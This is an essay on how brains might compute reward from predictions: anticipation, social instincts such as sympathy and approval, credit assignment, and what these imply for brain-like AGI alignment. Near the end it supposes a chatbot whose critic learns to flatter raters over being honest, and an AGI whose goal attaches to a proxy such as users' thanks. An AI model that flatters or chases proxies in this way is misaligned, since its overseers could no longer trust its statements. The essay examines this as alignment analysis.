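The men tended to prefer finding out early, and more strongly when the wait was longer. A critic that predicts only photographs should not produce this preference, because good news raises its estimate, bad news lowers it, and the average stays the same.

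In the model, a future reward R produces some pleasure at every moment of the wait. At time t, in a wait of length T, this is

a(t) = R e^(−ν(T − t))

where ν controls how steeply anticipation grows as the reward approaches. Ignoring discounting, the value of learning that the reward will come is

V = η ∫₀ᵀ a(t) dt + R

where η is the weight given to anticipation. Suppose R is 10, ν is 0.1 per second and η is 0.1. Anticipation then adds 3.9 over a 5-second wait and 9.8 over a 40-second wait.

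This alone doesn't explain the men's choices. With a 50% chance of reward, finding out gives the full 9.8 half the time, while keeping the secret gives half of 9.8 every time. Iigaya and colleagues therefore added a second assumption, that surprise increases the weight on anticipation:

η = η₀ + C|δ|

Here δ is the prediction error when the news arrives, and C sets the size of the boost. If good news doubles η and we ignore any dread after bad news, finding out before a 40-second wait has an average value of 9.8, compared with 4.9 for not finding out. For a 5-second wait, the values are 3.9 and 2.0, so the model predicts a stronger preference for finding out when the wait is long.

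This is prediction-based reward in mathematical form, because the pleasure depends on an expected photograph and adds up over the wait instead of cancelling when the wait ends. It is better evidence for rewarding thoughts than sensory preconditioning or the imagined meetings, because ordinary value predicts no preference for finding out. The men's preference grew with a longer wait, which counts against the alternative explanation that people learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. Such learning would make finding out attractive without any extra reward, but the attraction should shrink with a longer wait, because a distant photograph is worth less and is therefore a smaller good surprise.

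The main rival explanation is that people find information itself rewarding. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* (2018) found electrical signals at the scalp that fit both this explanation and anticipation. Iigaya and colleagues favour anticipation because people in other experiments avoided early news about unpleasant outcomes, and because a preference for information wouldn't obviously grow with the length of the wait. On either account, something besides the photograph is rewarding, and it depends on what the person knows.

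The scans fitted the model reasonably well. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the predicted pleasure of anticipation more closely than ordinary expected value. Midbrain dopamine areas responded to the news in line with a prediction error that included anticipation, though the ventral striatum did not show a clear response. Activity in the hippocampus rose with surprise and stayed higher while people waited for a photograph they knew was coming. These results don't test whether a fixed circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem produces the pleasure, and the learned systems of the cortex could produce it instead.

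### Why animals eat instead of daydreaming

If thinking about food were as rewarding as eating it, a hungry animal could think about food until it starved. Such animals would have quickly died out, so prediction-based reward needs a safeguard against this.

Imagining food may differ from expecting it. Someone lost in a desert can picture a glass of lemonade in detail without expecting to get one. In the rule g(p, b), the prediction p would then be low, so the fantasy would bring little reward. But looking for coins to pay for the lemonade is a more useful plan, and it may resemble drinking less closely than a vivid fantasy does. The learned predictors would still have to give the plan a higher score.

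Byrnes thinks the predictors can learn to value fantasies less than plans. People can tell whether they are planning or fantasising, so some signal in the cortex must distinguish the two, and the predictors could learn early in life that plans lead to reward more often. Fantasies would keep a little value because they sometimes turn into plans. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Sharpe's rats looked for food when they heard the preconditioned sound but wouldn't work to hear it, so an expectation can guide behaviour without having much value. But participants in Benoit's and Dabas's experiments knew the meetings were imaginary, and their preferences still changed.

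There is much stronger evidence that the brain corrects a prediction when the reward doesn't arrive, at least for real expectations. Dopamine firing fell after a missing reward in Schultz's monkeys and in the control rats of Zhang and colleagues. But a rat that expects a drop of sugar solution within a second can notice that it hasn't come, whereas someone daydreaming about a holiday doesn't expect it to arrive at any particular moment. Similarly, Dabas and colleagues think imagined events may help to maintain anxiety and depression because the outside world doesn't correct them.

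Hunger signals also return, as they did in Chen's mice when experimenters took the food away. Imagining food presumably reduces these signals even less than seeing real food does.

However, returning hunger is not enough by itself. Suppose that in the rule from the lemonade example, 10 × p × b, eating gives p = 1 and daydreaming gives p = 0.2. A hungry animal (b = 1) that eats gets a reward of 10, and then b falls to 0. One that daydreams gets only 2 at each moment, but it stays hungry, so the reward continues and after six moments totals 12, more than the reward for eating.

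The problem disappears if hunger is unpleasant. If hunger adds a reward of −3 at each moment, the daydreamer nets −1 each time, and eating is clearly better. Betley's finding that mice avoid activation of their hunger neurons supports this solution. Byrnes suggests another solution, that reward depends on changes in a prediction, which would cancel out over a daydream. But this is hard to reconcile with Iigaya's results, where anticipation has to build up over the wait to explain why people cared more about early news before longer delays.

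The two could be compatible if expecting something is rewarding at each moment but merely imagining it is not. The men in Iigaya's experiment knew that a photograph was coming and when, and they could not prolong the wait. Experimenters could test this by letting people extend the wait after good news, then comparing how long they chose to wait for a real photograph with how long they chose to imagine one they knew would never come.

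## Compassion and approval: rewards for thoughts about other people

People can enjoy thinking about something that will never happen to them, such as a friend's new job. This is hard to explain with a fixed reward system. Evolution can produce a circuit that responds to sweetness or a shortage of salt, but news of the job may come as a text message, and the genome can't specify which neurons will represent the friend, the job or the words.

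Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. He says he taught himself neuroscience largely to solve it, partly because he hopes similar rewards might make an AI care about people. He proposed a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He is confident about its basic parts, innate detectors and learned predictors, but calls the particular social instincts he builds from them speculative and "oversimplified at best".

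### From a text message to a reward

Suppose Maria has a headache when she gets a text from her friend Ana that says "I got the job!"

The process starts with innate detectors in the brainstem for faces, voices and other signs of a person. When one of them fires, it triggers what Byrnes now calls the social attention reflex. Ana's face and voice have triggered this reflex in Maria many times, and one of Maria's short-term predictors has learned to predict it from thoughts of Ana. The Steering Subsystem defers to this predictor, so just thinking of Ana sets off the reflex, even when the thought comes from a text message, which has no face or voice.

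The reflex draws Maria's attention to Ana and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own body. Normally, the parts of her cortex that represent feelings have to match signals from her body, which currently indicate a headache. During that fraction of a second, they can represent whatever fits the rest of the thought. Maria knows that people are pleased to get jobs they want, so her concept of pleasure becomes active.

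One of Maria's Thought Assessors predicts her own pleasure. It learned to respond to her concept of pleasure from times when she felt pleased herself, and it now responds weakly to the same concept in a thought about Ana. The Steering Subsystem treats this output as another person's pleasure only while the social attention reflex is active. The subsystem therefore needs only one signal that Maria is thinking about a person and another that the thought involves pleasure. It doesn't need a concept of Ana or of jobs.

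Two more signals determine what the pleasure is worth to Maria. One says how far the person is a friend or an enemy. The other is a brief jump in bodily arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake with that person. Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram, but a simple version in symbols is

R = 10 × G × u × F × A

Here G is 1 during the reflex and 0 otherwise, u is the other person's apparent pleasure (negative for displeasure), F runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and A is arousal, from 0 to 1. The 10 just sets the scale.

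| Maria's thought | u | F | A | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana got the job | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Ana lost her job | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −2.4 |
| A friendly neighbour got a job | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| An enemy got a job | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −2.4 |
| An enemy lost a job | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

This is an extreme form of prediction-based reward because learning affects every input. Even F and A depend partly on what Maria has learned about each person.

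It also creates a problem for the pleasure predictor. Maria has a headache, so ordinary training would teach the predictor to respond to "I am pleased" and ignore "Ana is pleased". In the May 2026 revision of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that this predictor learns only when people pay attention to their own bodily feelings. While Maria thinks about Ana, the predictor still produces an output, but its connections don't change.

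### Why sympathy would need a reward

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses the example of a spider to argue that the brain needs to compute some rewards from predictions. An innate circuit can detect a large spider in view, but not one that a person only knows is nearby. If only the sight of the spider brought negative reward, someone could close their eyes and feel better. They might stay nervous for a while because the situation is similar to seeing the spider, but the brain would eventually learn that unseen spiders bring no punishment. If a learned predictor also feeds into the reward, an unseen spider continues to bring punishment.

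This argument is stronger for friends than for spiders. An unseen spider might still bite, so a critic that looks ahead would give the situation a low value anyway. But a friend's suffering in another country may have no later consequences for the person thinking about it. Without a reward for the thought itself, the critic would probably stop giving the friend's suffering a low value.

Negative reward can also make people turn their attention away from others' distress. Maria can relieve her discomfort about Ana's suffering by helping, but also by thinking about something else, deciding that Ana is unimportant, or coming to see her as an enemy. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend. His suggestions include anxiety, which holds attention on unpleasant things, and the pleasure of being someone others would admire for their compassion.

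### The reward of imagined approval

That second pleasure is an example of what Byrnes calls Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes Maria want Ana to be happy, while Approval Reward makes her want Ana to be happy with her. If Ana's message had said "I got the job, thanks to your advice", Maria could have enjoyed both pleasures.

Byrnes thinks that one circuit produces both kinds of reward, as well as two others that involve enemies.

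| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

Schadenfreude Reward makes people enjoy an enemy's suffering, and Provocation Reward makes them want to pick fights.

The circuit doesn't detect whether Ana's pleasure is about Maria, so Byrnes's explanation depends on when the circuit is most active. Eye contact and a voice saying "hey" strongly trigger the social attention reflex, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. Credit assignment therefore attaches many of the resulting rewards to the idea of being liked.

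This would also explain why compassion and the desire for approval don't always go together. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly notices distant voices would mostly learn to want approval. Many autistic people find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, and Byrnes suggests that this is why some of them care less about admiration but have fairly typical levels of compassion. He is explaining his everyday impressions, not measured differences.

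People can also get Approval Reward by imagining someone's reaction. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes writes that a compliment on a blog post gave him a strong urge to reread the post. He concluded that he was imagining the other person enjoying each paragraph. He thinks a typical person may do something like this 10,000 times a day, and that this produces pride, though each imagined reaction is much less rewarding than real praise.

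Imagined disapproval could similarly discourage someone from breaking a rule even when they are sure nobody will find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which can make people anxious even if they know the spider can't escape.

If imagined approval is rewarding, it is unclear why people work to earn real approval. A reader of the 2024 essay raised a similar objection, that people could make themselves happy by telling themselves that a friend was happy. Byrnes replied that people who know a friend is unhappy generally can't think that the friend is happy, although they do sometimes talk themselves into such beliefs. This seems right, but he adds that part of his reasoning involves details of brain algorithms that he doesn't want to discuss publicly, so readers can't fully assess his answer.

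Envy is another difficulty, because a friend's success sometimes hurts. Byrnes treats envy as a frustrated craving, not a social instinct. A child who sees Sally drinking juice is reminded of juice they can't have, and the frustration may then make Sally seem more like an enemy. This is plausible, but it lets the theory explain either joy or misery at Ana's news. When a reader suggested psychological experiments to test these ideas, Byrnes replied that he could easily explain almost any result. The theory will be hard to test until someone can measure the signals directly.

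### Mice that watch a fight

*Hypothalamic neurons that mirror aggression* (2023), by Taehong Yang, Nirao Shah and colleagues, reports a related finding in mice. Some neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus are active both when a male fights and when he watches other males fight.

*Scientists discover mirror neurons in mice and find they're tuned to aggression* (Bai, 2023) describes tests of these neurons. When a mouse watched a fight through a transparent divider, its neurons responded even if it had never fought or seen a fight before. They did not respond when it watched other mice sniff, groom or run on a wheel, and the response to fights disappeared when it turned away or the lights went out. In fighting mice, the smell of pheromones triggered the neurons instead. Inhibiting the neurons reduced attacks and threats to about a third of the normal number. Activating them tripled attacks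 on males and made mice attack females and threaten their own reflections.

A second laboratory found a similar overlap. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) studied a slow, persistent pattern of activity in the same region and found that about 70% of the neurons contributing to it were the same whether a mouse was fighting or watching a fight. The researchers then removed the other mice and used light to reactivate five of these neurons at a time. Activity built up over successive pulses and faded slowly. They interpret the pattern as an aggressive internal state that varies in intensity and can outlast its cause.

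These experiments directly support one part of Byrnes's sketch, that innate circuits in the hypothalamus can respond to what other animals are doing. They don't show that the watcher represents another mouse's feelings. The fight might simply make the watcher aggressive, whereas Byrnes's circuit has to keep another individual's feelings separate from one's own. A scientist quoted in Bodemeier Loayza Careaga's *Mouse Brain Cells Activate When They Witness a Fight* says that most evidence links this region to producing behaviour and not necessarily to anything cognitive.

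If the hypothalamus can respond to the sight of a fight without learning, as the response in inexperienced mice suggests, it might also respond to a smile or a happy voice. Reward would then be observation-based, a simpler mechanism that doesn't require activating one's own pleasure predictor. Byrnes doubts that innate responses to facial expressions are the main explanation in people, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. Innate responses to voices could still explain some of those intuitions, but they couldn't explain Maria's pleasure at a text message.

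Adjei, Qasem and colleagues (2025), in *Familiarity Gates Socially Transmitted Aggression via the Medial Amygdala*, found that male mice became more aggressive after watching a familiar mouse attack an intruder, but not after watching an unfamiliar mouse do so. Female mice showed no such increase. A mouse has to learn which individuals are familiar, so the effect must depend on learned information about the attacker. This is compatible with signals like F and A, but they measured later aggression, which doesn't show whether watching the fight was rewarding.

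Helping behaviour provides better evidence of social reward in rodents. Byrnes cites a 2015 study in which rats chose the arm of a maze that benefited another rat, and a 2014 study in which they freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them. He concedes that these results could be explained without his circuit. For example, rats might make a particular squeak when happy, and other rats might find the sound innately rewarding.

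### What experiments on people can add

Human experiments can test thoughts more directly, but they reveal less about the circuit. Studies of vicarious reward (reward from someone else's good fortune) often scan people while another person wins money. Suppose Maria's striatum becomes more active when Ana wins. The activity might reflect a reward for Ana's happiness, or a rise in value because a happy Ana is better company and might buy dinner.

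In the two-player investment game, players may also have been competing with their partners instead of sharing in their success. The experiments on imagined meetings come closer to Approval Reward, because some scenes in Dabas's study involved signs of goodwill, such as a birthday greeting. But there too, the pleasure could have come from learned value.

The middle steps of Byrnes's mechanism remain conjecture. None of these experiments tests whether thinking about a friend briefly turns attention away from one's own body, or whether a predictor trained on one's own pleasure then responds to the friend's. Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified the neurons that distinguish friends from enemies. He guesses that they form two groups in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, like the neurons for hunger and fullness. To find the social attention reflex, he suggests identifying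 an innate face detector and testing each cell group it signals.

### Learning to care from ordinary rewards

People might not need an innate social reward. Babies get food and warmth from people who often smile at them, and older children find that pleased adults are more generous than angry ones. A critic could therefore learn to value other people's happiness and approval as predictors of ordinary rewards.

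Culture could then teach people what to approve of. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that, from early in human history, approval and disapproval passed on norms by reinforcing and punishing behaviour. This would explain why different societies admire different things, but so would Byrnes's account, in which the reward is innate and people learn what triggers it. UC Santa Barbara's *Pride — Sin or Incentive?* reports that people correctly predict which personal qualities those around them value and feel pride accordingly. They could make those predictions with or without an innate reward for approval, so the finding fits both accounts.

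Byrnes relies on ordinary rewards to explain how people began to punish those who break norms. A reader pointed out that punishing someone earns approval only if others already understand it as a sign of what the punisher values. Byrnes suggests that this understanding starts with ordinary conflicts. If Alice wants pizza and Beth argues for sushi, Alice gets angry because Beth is making her evening worse. Onlookers learn that people get angry about things they think are bad, and can later use anger to show which norms they support.

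Beren Millidge, lead author of *Reward Bases*, proposed in 2023 that empathy might be a by-product of learning about reward. If the brain represents someone else's pain much like one's own, it may respond to both similarly. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Someone else's stubbed toe doesn't hurt, so the brain should learn to tell the cases apart. This is a good objection to empathy as a lasting by-product, and explains why Byrnes's own circuit has to pause learning. It is weaker against the idea that children learn to care because other people's moods affect them, since those effects are real.

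The accounts make different predictions about how people respond to someone else's happiness when it has no consequences for them. Suppose people regularly hear a particular tone, followed by news that an old friend whom they will never meet again is doing well. If the friend's happiness has only learned value, the tone should gradually lose its appeal because nothing else rewarding follows. If the thought of a happy friend itself produces reward, the tone should stay attractive. Experimenters would have to make sure that participants weren't getting bored and didn't expect anyone to admire them for caring.

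### What psychopathy might reveal

If people learn social values from ordinary rewards and culture, someone with normal appetites, intelligence and upbringing should usually acquire them. Psychopathy seems to be an exception. Byrnes thinks the most typical kind (he uses the word "sociopath") comes from unusually low bodily arousal. In the formula, lowering arousal (A) to 0.05 would reduce Maria's reward for Ana's new job from 2.4 to 0.24. Food would be just as rewarding, because arousal doesn't multiply most other innate rewards.

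He uses this to explain why sociopaths often try to make others pity them, a habit the psychologist Martha Stout has described. Most people dislike looking pathetic, which limits how often they use the tactic, but someone with little Approval Reward wouldn't mind.

Low arousal could also fit the learned-values account, because a child who barely reacts to being scolded or losing a treat has less chance to learn that other people's feelings matter. If people with psychopathy learned normally from losing money or feeling mild pain but still didn't care about others, that would favour an innate social reward. If they were equally poor at learning from all kinds of punishment, ordinary learning could explain much more of the condition. Evidence that psychopathy depended mainly on how carers had treated a child would also support the learned-values account. Byrnes thinks inherited differences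 in innate drives explain more of adult personality than upbringing does, but people could also inherit differences in how they learn.

Some findings about what people with psychopathic traits enjoy don't fit his simple version. Psychologists have found that people with more of these traits tend to enjoy treating others callously and to get less enjoyment from friendly contact. A low value of A predicts indifference to other people's suffering, not pleasure in it. People with more of the interpersonal traits, such as manipulativeness, also responded relatively faster for social rewards than for money, possibly because they especially value admiration.

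In a discussion of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes suggests that sociopaths who seek dominance may have a strong separate drive to be feared. Such a drive might explain why someone enjoys cruelty, but it less easily explains a desire to be admired. The learned-values account, which holds that people learn to care about others from the help and goodwill they receive, also has difficulty explaining cruelty, since people who enjoy hurting others often lose that help and goodwill.

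## From one bite of cake to a lasting goal, in people and in brain-like AGI

A momentary reward can create a desire that lasts for years. But the reward, whether it comes from a friend's good news or from sugar on the tongue, changes later behaviour only if the brain connects it to something the person can think about again. Byrnes calls this step credit assignment. His main example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. He uses it to explain how people come to want things and what a brain-like AGI (one that learns the way the brain does) might want.

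### From a taste to a plan

When Byrnes takes a bite of the cake, his cortex represents something like "I'm eating prinsesstårta". Innate circuits detect the sweetness and set the valence high. The Thought Assessors then adjust their connections so that the same concept later predicts both a sweet taste and a high valence. Byrnes compares this to a fine paintbrush painting positive valence onto his concept of the cake.

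Later, with no cake in sight, Byrnes thinks of dropping a hint to his family before his birthday. Because the thought includes prinsesstårta, the assessors give it a high score, so it stays in mind and he drops the hint. He describes the cake as a goal of his "at least when I'm thinking about it". The goal lasts because the connections last, but they have no effect until a thought activates the concept.

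The learning rule from the sweater example covers this case if each concept has its own weight and a thought's valence is the sum of the weights of its concepts. Suppose the first bite brings a reward of 10, each correction is half the error, and the cake's weight starts at 0. One bite raises the weight to 5. If the idea of seeming greedy has a weight of −2, the plan to drop a hint has a valence of 5 − 2 = 3, which is higher than the valence of saying nothing, 0.

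None of this requires prediction-based reward. The bite could produce reward through the tongue's sweetness receptors, and the appeal of the plan could be ordinary learned value. Byrnes's theory becomes distinctive when he adds nausea. He observes that when people feel very sick, even planning to eat cake or thinking about cake in the abstract becomes mildly unpleasant. A fixed rule that combined predicted eating with present nausea would have this effect, but so would a critic that had learned from earlier illnesses how bad food is on a queasy stomach. Most adults have had plenty of chances to learn that.

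*Social agency* (2026), an online essay, disputes the planning step. It argues that Byrnes has learned from other people to associate thinking about food with ordering it, so he doesn't need to search a model of the world for a plan. An unfamiliar obstacle would help distinguish between the two accounts. If the only Swedish bakery in town closed, someone with only the association would be stuck, while a planner might think of asking a Swedish colleague for a recipe. Both accounts could be partly right, because culture may supply most of the plans that come to mind while valence determines which ones a person carries out.

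### Which thought gets the credit

Byrnes's first approximation is that whatever thought is active when the reward arrives gets the credit, so timing matters. Suppose a stranger punches someone in the back while they are thinking about last night's television. Byrnes thinks their attention switches to the pain before the assessors update, though the programme may still get a little of the credit. If the assessors updated immediately, the person would come to dread the programme. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes the same sequence for a person who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. An innate detector pulls their attention to the spider before the fear predictors learn anything, so they come to fear spiders and not Taylor Swift.

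Food poisoning needs a different rule, because nausea usually starts hours after the meal. Byrnes cites a 2015 paper by Adaikkan and Rosenblum on neurons in the insular cortex, which represents tastes. After these neurons fire, a molecular mechanism keeps them in a special state for several hours. When nausea comes, the brain links it to the neurons in that state, whatever the person is thinking about by then. In the learning rule, any taste whose neurons are still in that state would count as part of the current thought. Reinforcement learning specialists call a temporary marker like this an eligibility trace.

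A predictor can also learn only from the inputs it receives. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they do not easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the nausea predictor gets signals about taste but not about sights and sounds, while the freezing predictor gets the opposite. Restricting the inputs speeds up learning by ruling out unlikely causes. Dickinson's nausea at the sight of watermelon on the stalls seems to be a counterexample, but seeing the fruit could have brought its taste to mind.

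Credit also tends to stay with the idea that first receives it. Suppose someone wins a prize worth 10 while thinking about both their hard work and their lucky underwear. If neither idea had any weight before, repeated wins would give each a weight of 5. If hard work already had a weight of 10, the error would be zero and the underwear would gain no weight, which is the blocking effect again. Byrnes notes that a better predictor can still displace an earlier one, but an equally good one can't, because no error is left to drive learning. So two people with the same innate rewards could end up with different goals if they encountered the same things in a different order.

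People have little direct control over any of this. Byrnes once cried when his boss yelled at him, although he very much wanted not to cry. He thinks people can still talk themselves into liking something if they manage to think the right thoughts at the right times, which would explain some motivated reasoning.

### What the genome can specify

On this account, evolution supplies the rewards and the learning rule, and concepts are learned from experience. Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that this sharply limits which values can be innate. Before training an AI, nobody can write a program that will find its concept of a tree, and Turner observes that the genome faces the same symbol grounding problem. He infers that the genome can't hardwire a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes people afraid, or detectors for thoughts about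 family, sunk costs or someone's higher status. It could hardwire a detector for cute faces, because signals from the eye arrive at predictable places.

Perhaps each concept forms in a predictable position relative to simpler ones, such as edges and shapes. Turner replies that people blind from birth also care about other people, even though their cortex is laid out very differently. He put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events at about 4%, then 8%, then 3%.

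Byrnes accepts much of this. Discussing *The heritability of human values* (2022), a critique of the theory of values that Turner developed with Quintin Pope, he calls it implausible that the genome connects particular "death" neurons to the hypothalamus. He also doubts that people have an innate fear of death, but he thinks the genome could produce one indirectly, with the help of learning algorithms. He objects to Turner and Pope's description of the innate reward circuitry as "crude". He estimates that describing it would take perhaps thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants.

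*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives an example of an indirect route. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a large object nearby, usually its mother, and follows it from then on. Byrnes proposes that a simple innate detector trains a predictor during those hours, after which the predictor stops learning. The predictor's output reaches the brainstem along a fixed connection, so an innate rule can reward staying close to this particular goose even though the genome contains no description of her. Other objects can easily trigger the detector, so some goslings follow boots or boxes instead.

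When a commenter raised imprinting in the discussion of Turner's essay, Turner answered that it relies on sights and sounds, which the genome could always access. That is true of the training, but it leaves out the useful result, which is that a fixed circuit can then respond to something the animal has learned. The same mechanism might work for thoughts. Turner asks why people care about each other if the genome can't build circuits that detect and reward thoughts about people, and Byrnes answers that thoughts of Ana can trigger Maria's social attention reflex.

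Turner is probably right that no innate circuit fires exactly when someone thinks about death or family. The claim in his title is stronger, and it would be false if Byrnes's predictors exist, because rough detection would be enough to shape values. Another commenter argued that thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon already activates old bodily fear circuits. Turner expected some such activation, but knew of no evidence that it gives the genome meaningful access to abstract concepts. His doubt remains reasonable, because the best-mapped case, the path from a learned tone to freezing, involves a very simple concept.

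### Goals that come before rewards

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) reverse the order of the cake story. They propose that people first adopt a goal and then find progress towards it rewarding. They agree with Byrnes that the natural world doesn't supply rewards the way a video game supplies points, and they call this the "reward paradox". A hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian, and moods and moral attitudes are hard to treat as part of the external environment.

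Their solution extends Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic theory from hunger and thirst to goals such as financial security, moral worth and professional status. Reward is still the decrease in a person's distance from a set point.

A student who decides to become a lawyer might start 10 units away from that goal. Getting into law school brings her to 6, for a reward of 4. She can judge each step by whether it brings her closer to the goal, without comparing every possible future. This fits how people work hard to finish a puzzle or climb a mountain. Juechems and Summerfield also cite taxi drivers who go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even on days with plenty of customers.

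In one brain-scanning experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to the smaller of the two counts, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants paid 2. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex tracked the size of the imbalance, while activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice corrected it. The brain evidently keeps track of distance from a goal, but because the payment rule made balance profitable, the ordinary value of the money could explain why people pursued it.

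The theory's main gap is that it doesn't explain where goals come from. Set points for water and energy are presumably innate, but nobody is born wanting to be a lawyer. If people choose goals for the rewards they bring, and rewards measure progress towards goals, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that simple needs lead to more complex goals, and that friends and advertising contribute, but they admit they don't know how people set goals.

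The theory also needs the goal to stay fixed. Suppose the student, still 10 units from being a lawyer, decides to become a legal secretary instead, which is only 4 units away. If her brain compared the old distance with the new one, giving up on being a lawyer would produce a reward of 6. Holding the set point fixed avoids this, but then the theory can't describe what happens when people change goals.

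Credit assignment could fill the gap. If the student once enjoyed winning an argument in front of an admiring teacher, the reward could attach to the idea of being a lawyer, and that idea would then attract her without any circularity. A reward for progress could in turn explain why she keeps going through years of dull reading. If both were at work, reward would depend on learning even more than it does in Byrnes's model, because experience would set the target as well as the prediction.

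### Wanting only what one can represent

If credit goes to concepts, a brain-like AGI's goals would consist of concepts in its own world-model. Byrnes infers that it could not want something it had never conceived of, even if it would find that thing rewarding. A reader objected that someone who loves two breeds of cat surely already likes a third, similar breed they have never met. Byrnes replied that people don't usually say they liked their boyfriend a year before they knew he existed, although they would have liked him if they had thought of him.

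He is right about the word "like", but the limit is less strict than it sounds. People can want something under a general description, such as a cake nobody has invented yet or whatever is inside a wrapped parcel. An AGI with a concept of "new discoveries" could similarly pursue things it had not yet imagined.

The limit matters more during training. If designers rewarded a young AGI for helping people before it had a concept of people's welfare, the credit would have to go to some concept it did have, such as "the user says thank you". If that concept predicted the rewards well enough, the AGI would have little prediction error left to learn anything better from.

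Having the right concept might not be enough, either. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* considers a chatbot whose critic reads the chatbot's internal thoughts and learns to predict the approval of human raters. The critic could learn a kind of honesty, favouring statements that match the chatbot's beliefs. But the chatbot also models what the rater believes, and the critic would predict approval better by favouring statements that match the rater's beliefs instead. Suppose the two sets of beliefs differ in 10 conversations out of 100, and raters reward whatever they believe. A critic that favours honesty would mispredict approval in those 10 conversations, and each error would train it to favour honesty less and flattery more.

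This example assumes that the critic keeps learning and starts without human habits. According to the essay, current language models are different because they start by learning from human text, which probably helps make them mostly nice.

### Concepts that differ from ours

An AGI's concepts might also not match ours. People have concepts such as ghosts, which match nothing in the real world, and an AGI told to respect someone's wishes about ghosts would have to decide what those wishes refer to. An AGI that understood more than people do could have concepts that people lack. *What Values May an AI Learn?* compares this to someone from 500 years ago listening to a physics student talk about voltage.

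Many concepts would probably match. Anyone who studied the Earth would find it useful to group trees together, and researchers have found recognisable concepts inside neural networks, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, though they can't yet interpret many of the other patterns. Love and laughter may be harder to learn for a system without the circuits that produce them in people. Greater ability could also make human concepts less useful. A commenter on Turner's essay pointed out that people treat a coin toss as random only because they can't calculate the air currents and the spin.

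Some evidence from people is more encouraging. Another participant in the same discussion noted that blind people lack visual concepts but are no less moral, and that people who learn quantum physics don't usually stop caring about their families. So human values can survive fairly large changes in concepts. But all these people have similar innate rewards, which could keep attaching value to the new concepts, and an AGI with different rewards would not have that protection.

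### Preferences that depend on the description

The assessors score thoughts, and a thought always includes some features of a situation and leaves out others. Byrnes concludes that an AGI's preference between two outcomes could reverse when they are described differently. His example is a choice of prizes between five lovely plates (A), the same five plus ten ugly ones (B), and five acceptable plates (C). A lovely plate might be worth 10, an acceptable one 6 and an ugly one 1.

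| Choice | What comes to mind | Scores | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Total worth of the plates | A 50, B 60 | B |
| B or C | Average quality | B 4, C 6 | C |
| C or A | Average quality | C 6, A 10 | A |

The preferences are circular, so someone could in principle swap B for C, C for A and A for B forever, paying a little each time. A reader objected that B is plainly better than C because the owner can throw the ugly plates away. Byrnes answered that many people wouldn't think of this if the plates were mixed together in one set. As far as he knows, nobody has run this exact experiment, though psychologists have found similar effects.

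Byrnes expects intelligent machines to have circular preferences too, but fewer as they learn. An agent that notices it is working against itself can satisfy more of its preferences by stopping. This seems plausible for choices that come up often, but it doesn't tell us which preference would remain. An AGI that resolved its conflicting preferences about plates might end up caring about their total worth or their average quality, and the equivalent choice about human lives would matter a great deal.

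Scoring thoughts also allows preferences that aren't about outcomes. A person can dislike the idea of breaking a promise even when breaking it would lead to a better result, and an AGI could dislike the idea of deceiving someone in the same way.

### Changing an AGI's motives at once

When programmers change the reward function of a model-free system that plays Atari games, its behaviour changes slowly, because it has to relearn its values. Byrnes thinks that people could redirect a brain-like AGI immediately if its designers trained a separate value predictor for each innate drive and used a fixed rule to add up the weighted scores. Changing the weights would then change the appeal of every plan, including plans for the distant future.

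Suppose an AGI has drives for curiosity and for helping its users.

| Plan | Curiosity | Helping | Total with weights 1 and 1 | Total with weights 0.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend a month studying an odd result | 8 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Finish the report its users asked for | 1 | 6 | 7 | 9.5 |

The new weights reverse its choice without any further training. People could also use the separate scores to see which drive made a plan attractive, even if they couldn't follow the plan itself. Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability" because it covers only a few questions chosen in advance.

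The arithmetic is the same as in Millidge's model of the salt rats, and it works for any AI with several value predictors. Animal experiments give less support to the idea that such changes affect distant plans. Dickinson and Balleine's thirsty rats didn't favour the lever for sugar water, and Byrnes thinks bodily predictions usually fade when an outcome is several steps away. He also points out that people who are tired or sad can lose interest in their deepest ambitions, but this may be because a low mood makes everything less attractive. A brain-like AGI might therefore have this feature only if its designers added it.

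The scores could also become outdated. Each one predicts how far a plan will satisfy a drive if the AGI keeps behaving as it did during training. If the new weights also changed its later choices, some of these predictions would be wrong until it learned from the results.

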